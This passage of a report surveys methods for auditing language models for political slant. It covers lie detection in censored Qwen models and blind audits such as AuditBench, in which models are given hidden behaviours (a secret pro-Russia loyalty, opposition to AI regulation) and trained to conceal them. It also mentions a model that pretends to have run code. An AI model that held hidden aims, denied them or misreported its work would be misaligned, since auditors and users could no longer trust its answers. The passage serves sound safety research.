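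The reference facts come from other language models, which is a weakness. If GPT-4.1 mini regularly repeated an error that Gemini also accepted, Qwen would lose marks for a correct answer. This could affect the scoring of some facts, but it would hardly explain the large differences between the models.

### Honesty training on unrelated subjects

The most informative experiment fine-tuned the Qwen models on examples of honesty unrelated to China. In some examples, the assistant answered honestly despite a system prompt that encouraged it to deceive. In others, it admitted that it had already deceived someone. The training used only the honest replies.

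| Measure | Larger Qwen, before | After | Smaller Qwen, before | After | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score | 43 | 52 | 17 | 40 | 94 |
| Reference facts mentioned per answer | 45% | 55% | 14% | 52% | 82% |
| Answers that contradict a fact | 37% | 33% | 45% | 37% | 4% |
| Refusals | 6% | 4% | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| Facts recovered over ten answers | 69% | 77% | 26% | 73% | 98% |

The smaller model changed far more. Before training, an auditor who asked it every question ten times would have recovered about a quarter of the facts and might have concluded that the model had never learned the rest. After training, the same procedure recovered nearly three-quarters. The training data contained none of those facts, so the model must have already learned them.

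The training was better at bringing out true statements than at stopping false ones, so an answer can mention more of the truth and still contradict part of it. In the larger model, the drop from 37% to 33% is about the size of the variation between runs.

It is less certain that the improvement came from the honesty content of the training data. Training on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful, though less than the honesty data did. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that almost any fine-tuning may weaken the censorship training, or that practice in following instructions may make models more honest. But when they kept the Alpaca questions and used answers written by DeepSeek, the models became less honest, which weakened censorship training alone cannot explain. Perhaps the models also learned from the answers what sort of assistant to be,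 as seems to have happened with the economics data.

The honesty examples are unlikely to have carried over habits from a Western model that wrote them, because the team found that honesty data written by the censored models themselves generally worked better.

Some other methods, which altered a model's internals or changed how the team prompted it, also worked well. The two best prompting methods raised the honesty score of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, from 15 to about 80 and cut the share of answers with a contradiction from 38% to between 6% and 13%. They also helped with MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5, the latter released in February 2026. No method removed all the falsehoods from any model's answers.

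### Models as judges of their own answers

The team then tested whether a censored model could recognise its own false answers. They showed the model a question and its answer, presented as another model's, and asked whether the answer was accurate. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of untruthful answers the model flags and the share of truthful answers it does not flag, so guessing would give 50%.

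The larger Qwen model scored 86%, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, judging the same answers. The smaller Qwen model scored 83%, compared with 96% for GPT-4.1 mini. The smaller model's errors were mostly false alarms, since it caught 96% of the untruthful answers but also flagged 29% of the truthful ones. The team left out answers on which its measures of honesty disagreed, so real use would include harder cases.

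The models scored much higher when the answer was presented as someone else's. When the team asked them directly whether their last response had been inaccurate, the larger model's score fell to 75% and the smaller one's to 34%. The smaller model did worse than guessing because it answered yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. An auditor who asks a chatbot whether it has lied may therefore learn very little, even if the same model would be a good judge in another setting.

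A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, scored 71% on the larger model and 83% on the smaller one. The team trained it on unrelated statements, so its success also suggests that the models represent some of their political answers as false.

False alarms are a problem when falsehoods are rare, just as they are when auditing a model's outputs for a rare slant. The larger Qwen model caught 81% of untruthful answers and wrongly flagged 8% of truthful ones. If only 5% of its answers were untruthful, about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

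The judge may also be responding to style. Official Chinese statements have a distinctive vocabulary, and a model could learn to associate it with unreliable answers on certain subjects, without checking any facts. An auditor could test this by rewriting true answers in official language and false ones in the style of an encyclopedia.

### Suppressed views and absorbed views

These methods depend on a gap between what a model outputs and what it represents as true. A slant that the model absorbed in pretraining may leave no such gap. A value judgement may not leave one either, because there is no underlying fact for the output to contradict. Casademunt and colleagues did not test this argument.

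| Case | What the model represents | What it says | What a lie detector could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed fact | Soldiers killed protesters in 1989 | They did not | A falsehood |
| Absorbed falsehood | They did not | They did not | Nothing |
| Missing fact | Nothing definite | It doesn't know, or invents something | Perhaps an invention |
| Absorbed value | Order matters more than protest | Order matters more than protest | Nothing |

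The same applies to the rent-cap example. If the toy model trained on the filtered documents were asked to judge its own answer that the cap was a mistake, it would presumably rate the answer favorably. Training it to be more honest would not add any documents about tenants to its training data.

The Chinese rules could produce both kinds of slant, because screening sources affects what a model learns and fine-tuning for the output tests affects what it says. If the screening lets a lot of forbidden material through, the model learns the facts and later training suppresses them, as happened with Qwen. If developers have tightened their review of training data, future models may know less. Their false answers would then be harder to detect, and a model could score as more honest on a lie detector because its developer had censored the corpus more thoroughly.

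Colville and colleagues offer some outside support for the argument. After DeepSeek became popular, developers released versions with the tendency to refuse removed, and tests still found official guidance in their answers. But removing refusals does not remove lies. When Casademunt and colleagues used a similar method on the smaller Qwen model, refusals almost disappeared, while the share of answers that contradicted a fact rose from 45% to 58%. The guidance left in DeepSeek could therefore be opinion the model had absorbed, or a second habit that nobody had removed could be suppressing what the model had learned.

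Absorption may also never be complete, because base models learn to write from many points of view. A model trained mostly on official news may still represent the official account as one side's version, so some trace of the gap could remain even if the model usually gives that account.

### How to test the argument

An experiment could separate the two cases by using an invented event, so that no model has prior knowledge of it. Suppose that police in a fictional town cleared a square by force and killed four people, while the town's official history claims that everyone went home peacefully. A team would train two copies of the same base model:

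- The suppressed copy reads accurate reports in pretraining and then learns from example conversations to give the official account.
- The absorbed copy reads only the official account in pretraining and then receives conversations on other subjects.

The team would adjust the training until both copies denied the deaths equally often, so that an audit of their outputs could not easily tell them apart. It would then have each copy judge its own answers, apply a probe to both, and fine-tune both on unrelated honesty data. If the argument is right, the suppressed copy should flag its denials and start to mention the four deaths, while the absorbed copy should do neither. If the absorbed copy also flagged its denials, either the argument would be wrong or the detector would be responding to something other than knowledge, such as the evasive style of the official history.

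The team could train further copies on corpora in which 1%, 2% or 10% of the documents about the event were accurate. This would show how much forbidden material a filter must leave in for a lie detector to work. The Chinese standard's software check sets a 2% limit across a whole corpus, which reveals little about the share on one subject, so the team would need to vary that share directly.

Researchers could run an easier first test on Waight and colleagues' retrained Llama by asking it to judge its new answer that China is not an autocracy. If it flagged the answer as false, that would suggest the retraining had not removed its earlier view. But whether a country is an autocracy depends partly on a definition, so the answer is not clearly true or false.

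A test for values would need documents that report the same deaths but differ on whether the mayor was right to send in the police. One copy of the model would learn to approve of the mayor in pretraining. Another would learn to disapprove in pretraining and then be fine-tuned to express approval. With no false statement to detect, the team would measure how far honesty training moved each copy's stance. It would also need a comparison with ordinary training data, since Alpaca alone can shift a model's politics. If honesty training moved the second copy much further than ordinary data did and left the first where it was, auditors would have a way to find suppressed values as well as suppressed facts, though they would still miss values the model had absorbed.

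## Blind audits of models with planted political aims

An audit that finds no hidden slant in a commercial chatbot is hard to interpret, because the auditor may have missed one. Researchers can measure how often auditors miss things by running blind audits, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden aim and another team, which does not know the aim, tries to find it.

An influential early example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. The hidden aim was to exploit errors in the reward model, the program that scores answers during preference training. Three of four teams of human auditors discovered it. But four teams are too few for comparing methods, and people who have learned the answer cannot take part again, so researchers have used language models as auditors instead. One of the automated auditors in Anthropic's *Building and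 evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

### The AuditBench experiment

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Two are political. One is opposition to AI regulation, which the model expresses when a conversation turns to a specific law. The other is a secret loyalty to Russia, expressed as a subtle preference for its geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The rest include flattering users and inventing citations about AI safety.

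The team taught each behaviour in two ways:

- By demonstration: the model trained on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations.
- Through documents: the model trained on 40,000 synthetic documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4, in which researchers test PRISM-4 and observe the behaviour. A system prompt later told the model that it was PRISM-4.

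The team also trained every model not to disclose its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This training made the auditor less successful. There were 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two levels of concealment.

The auditor, which the researchers call an investigator agent, was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write system prompts for the model under audit and hold long conversations with it. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An LLM judge counted the audit as a success if at least one guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits.

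This scoring cannot measure false alarms, because all 56 models had something to find. An auditor who followed the same procedure with an ordinary chatbot would still finish with ten suspicions. A smaller test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the test included only five models, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

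### What each tool added

| Tools available to the agent | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Plain chat and a helper for text completion | 58.0% |
| Plain chat and a helper for writing user messages | 53.2% |
| Plain chat and a helper for starting the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Plain chat and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Plain chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools take the model out of its usual role as an assistant. In one, text completion, the model continues a fragment of plain text outside any conversation. In another, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the third, it continues an answer whose opening words the auditor has written.

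These techniques did not help when the agent had to use them unaided, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. They worked when a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them all and returned the results. The agent was not very persistent on its own, and never tried unaided text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it.

Petri is a separate program that holds test conversations with a model. Its standard scenarios mostly concern opportunities for sabotage, and the agent tended to follow them instead of exploring on its own. Petri helped find some behaviours that plain chat often missed, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, so adding scenarios about politics might make it more useful for finding a political slant.

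Most companies' APIs offer little more than plain chat, so an outside auditor with a similar agent should expect a result closer to 35.5% than 58.0%. A more capable agent would probably do better.

Five of the 13 sets of tools were for white-box audits. They read or altered the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text:

- A sparse autoencoder separates the activations into many features with labels, such as one for government regulation, and lists the features that are active.
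- An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in ordinary words.
- The logit lens takes activations from partway through the computation and converts them into the words the model would produce if it stopped there.
- Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations to push the model towards a certain kind of answer. One version pushed it towards honesty, and another towards the sort of answer that follows an opening such as "my secret goal is".

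The internal tools helped a little with the easiest models, which were taught through documents and given the weaker concealment training. Success on these models averaged 46.9% across the five tools, compared with 40.2% for plain chat. For models taught by demonstration with the same concealment training, success was about 34% with or without the tools. For models with the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered success by three to four percentage points.

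Honesty steering hurt the audits most. The steered models often produced false confessions of misconduct, and the agent wasted effort following them up. Using this method on a commercial chatbot might likewise produce a false confession of political bias.

### Results for the two political behaviours

Plain chat almost never revealed the opposition to AI regulation. For the model taught through documents with the weaker concealment training, the results out of 16 audits were:

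| Tools available to the agent | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Helper for starting the model's answers | 15 |
| Helper for text completion | 15 |

The sparse autoencoder listed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. The agent then asked about AI policy and found that the model's answers were sceptical of regulating AI but not of regulating other fields. With plain chat alone, the agent had little reason to raise the subject. An auditor looking specifically for political slant would probably ask about AI laws early on and succeed more often than once in 16 attempts.

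Repeating a weak audit is a poor substitute for a good tool. If each plain-chat audit has a 1 in 16 chance of success, 16 audits have about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − (15/16)¹⁶). But the auditor would have 160 guesses and no easy way to tell which, if any, was right.

These counts may also overstate how well the tools work. Sheshadri and colleagues developed and adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including this one and two of the models with the loyalty to Russia. The counts also come from a single model, so they measure how reliably the agent found this aim, not how well it would find other political aims.

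The loyalty to Russia appears to be harder to find by questioning. In a March 2026 summary of the project, Sheshadri and colleagues list it among the behaviours that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out at all. Detecting a subtle preference can also take more questions than the agent could ask. By the earlier formula, detecting a shift from 50% to 53% in support for a policy takes 4,350 questions. Even at 20 tokens each, those questions would use 87,000 tokens, more than three times the agent's limit.

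There may also have been little loyalty to find. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 of the behaviours in smaller versions that Sheshadri's team had built on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and much more often than the original Qwen did. The model built to oppose AI regulation passed, but the one built to be loyal to Russia failed. The Llama versions may be different, since all of them showed their behaviours more than the original Llama did. Still, an audit can fail because the slant is well hidden or because it is weak, and a weak slant would also affect fewer users.

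### Why aims taught through documents were easier to find

The helper for text completion found 86.6% of the behaviours taught through documents when the concealment training was weaker, and 82.6% when it was stronger. Each combination of teaching method and concealment has 14 models, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies an average for the models taught by demonstration:

(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 = 31.4%

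The most likely reason is that the documents describe the behaviour explicitly. A model trained on thousands of reports that PRISM-4 opposes AI regulation may produce another such report when it continues a fragment of text, and the agent can read the answer in that report. In a demonstration, the assistant criticises one law after another, but no sentence states that it always does so.

The two training sets also differed in size and dilution. One had 40,000 documents, all about the planted behaviour, while the other had 3,000 demonstrations mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the gap comes from the wording, the amount of text or the dilution.

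A model trained on demonstrations can still reveal its planted behaviour. One model had learned to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the helper had it write messages as a user, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated employees of different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 audits of the version taught by demonstration. A model trained to favour a party only when talking to voters in one region might reveal the region by inventing users who live there.

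The 86.6% success rate for documents would probably not hold for a slant spread thinly through a pretraining corpus. Newspaper columns against welfare spending, for example, do not mention the model that will later be trained on them. Any language model sometimes continues a fragment with such a column, so the auditor would have to count how often this model did so and compare the result with another model's. The 86.6% is more relevant to documents that describe how an AI behaves, like those Tice and colleagues used to shape their models' conduct.

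### Traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model

Fine-tuning on a single subject can also leave a mark on a model's activations that is visible even when the model reads about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text through models before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

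δⱼ = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)

They then converted δ into words and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate the changes. One of the models was a student model that favored cats, taken from Cloud and colleagues' number-list experiments. Its δ converted into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

An agent with this information and five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent with 50 questions but no access to the activations identified it for 39%. The researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake baking, for instance, a model can predict the examples slightly better by always favouring baking.

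The trace shrank sharply when the researchers mixed in unrelated web text, even at one part to ten parts fine-tuning data. With equal amounts, the agents' average grade was no longer above 2 out of 5, where 2 meant naming the topic. The kind of broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

Opinions in a pretraining corpus are far more diluted than the planted documents in Minder and colleagues' tests. Their most diluted mixture had two web documents for every planted one. In Ceron and colleagues' sample of RefinedWeb, 968 of 200,000 documents, or about one in 207, took a side on an expanded welfare state. Minder and colleagues' method also needs a copy of the model from before the slant entered, and no such copy exists if slanted documents were present from the start of pretraining. A developer that saved copies during training could still look for a slant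 added near the end. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, documents added at that stage had lasting effects at low cost.

Auditors with access to the training data can also search it for a planted aim. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that reviewing the data exposed a planted political loyalty that questioning the model rarely revealed.

An accidental flaw in AuditBench shows how training data can explain a model's behaviour. When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned the agent's conversations, they noticed that some models carried on after their answers and invented the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the conversations they sampled. The cause was in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples in the affected sets had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected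 models and reran the experiments. The AuditBench success rates given above come from that revision.

### Training a model to reveal its own behaviour

A newer approach trains models to describe themselves. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, giving each a known behaviour. They then trained a single small add-on that made any of these copies describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the same add-on to a new model built on the same base and ask that model what it has learned.

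The investigator agent succeeded in 59% of AuditBench audits with this tool and 53% with the next-best tool. Both figures predate the correction, so they are not comparable with the 58.0% for text completion. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) created extra training cases by averaging the weights of pairs of fine-tuned models. This raised the share of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points over their own baseline.

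False alarms are a serious weakness of the add-on. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to models without the behaviours it was trained on, it often made them falsely report those behaviours. An add-on trained on many partisan models might therefore make a balanced model report that it is partisan.

The add-on may also reveal a model's behaviours without revealing the aim behind them. It brought out 16 of 52 related behaviours in a replica of the model from the 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, compared with two without it. But the model never stated its underlying aim, which was to get high scores from the reward model. Similarly, an auditor might learn that a model opposes sanctions, arms shipments and a new military base without learning that it favours a particular government.

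Kane and colleagues instead fine-tune the model on examples of a suspected behaviour, updating only a small share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour tends to pick it up faster than one that does not. To test the model that opposes AI regulation, they used 200 answers on a related but different subject, which dismissed safety checks and urged the rapid release of advanced AI. The method distinguished this model, and the six others that had passed their check, from the original Qwen.

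The seven models were relatively easy cases because each showed its behaviour clearly when triggered. The team has not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. Like the gradient methods for finding hidden traits in data, this one requires the auditor to suspect a behaviour before testing for it. A model that quickly learned left-wing answers on welfare might only be showing the ordinary leaning of web text. Kane and colleagues were able to compare each model with the Qwen model it came from, but when a slant comes from pretraining, there is no clean original to compare against.

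### Whether planted aims resemble real ones

The researchers gave each model one explicit behaviour through a concentrated block of training at the end, and few real political slants would enter a model that way. Minder and colleagues warn that such models may not realistically represent the effects of broader training, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be easier to audit than models whose behaviour emerged more diffusely. The Chinese state articles that Waight and colleagues traced came from millions of scattered web documents, which leave much less for an internal tool to pick up.

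In another respect, the planted aims may be harder to find than real ones. The researchers trained their models to deny having them, but nobody seems to have trained GPT-5.5 to hide its left-leaning answers, and a reporter found them with 30 questions. The success rates on AuditBench could therefore overstate or understate how easily audits would find slants in ordinary chatbots.

However, some forms of capture would look much like the experiment. A company that fine-tuned a model on a few hundred slanted answers, as Graham and colleagues did with economics, would also be adding a narrow dataset to a finished model. AuditBench is a reasonable guide to that case, and its results suggest that an auditor should not put much trust in an audit that finds nothing.

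Suppose a government agency believes there is a 10% chance that a vendor has planted a political aim by demonstration. Its auditor finds such aims 31.4% of the time and, generously, never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a planted aim becomes

(0.10 × 0.686) / (0.10 × 0.686 + 0.90) = 7.1%

The audit has barely changed the agency's estimate. With the 86.6% success rate for aims taught through documents, the chance would fall to about 1.5%. The agency could not choose between these figures without knowing how the vendor had trained the model.

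Researchers can also test their methods on models in which nobody planted anything for an experiment. Casademunt and colleagues, for example, applied lie detection to censored Qwen models. Kane and colleagues tested their method on Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes pretends to have run code. When fine-tuning updated only 5% of the trainable weights, the model reached 64% of the level of pretence it showed after unrestricted fine-tuning. The figure was 0% for two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model, including lashing out at users.

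Comparing the internal features of different companies' models has produced the most directly political evidence. Anthropic reports that its comparison tool found a "Chinese Communist Party Alignment" feature in Qwen3-8B and in a DeepSeek model built on it. The feature controls pro-government censorship and propaganda, and the American models in the comparison lacked it. The tool also found an "American Exceptionalism" feature in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This approach doesn't need an earlier copy of the same model, so it could reveal a slant present since pretraining. It would miss any slant that all the compared models share, and a single comparison can produce thousands of candidate features, most of them probably harmless. Finding the American Exceptionalism feature does not show whether Meta chose that outlook or the model picked it up from American websites.
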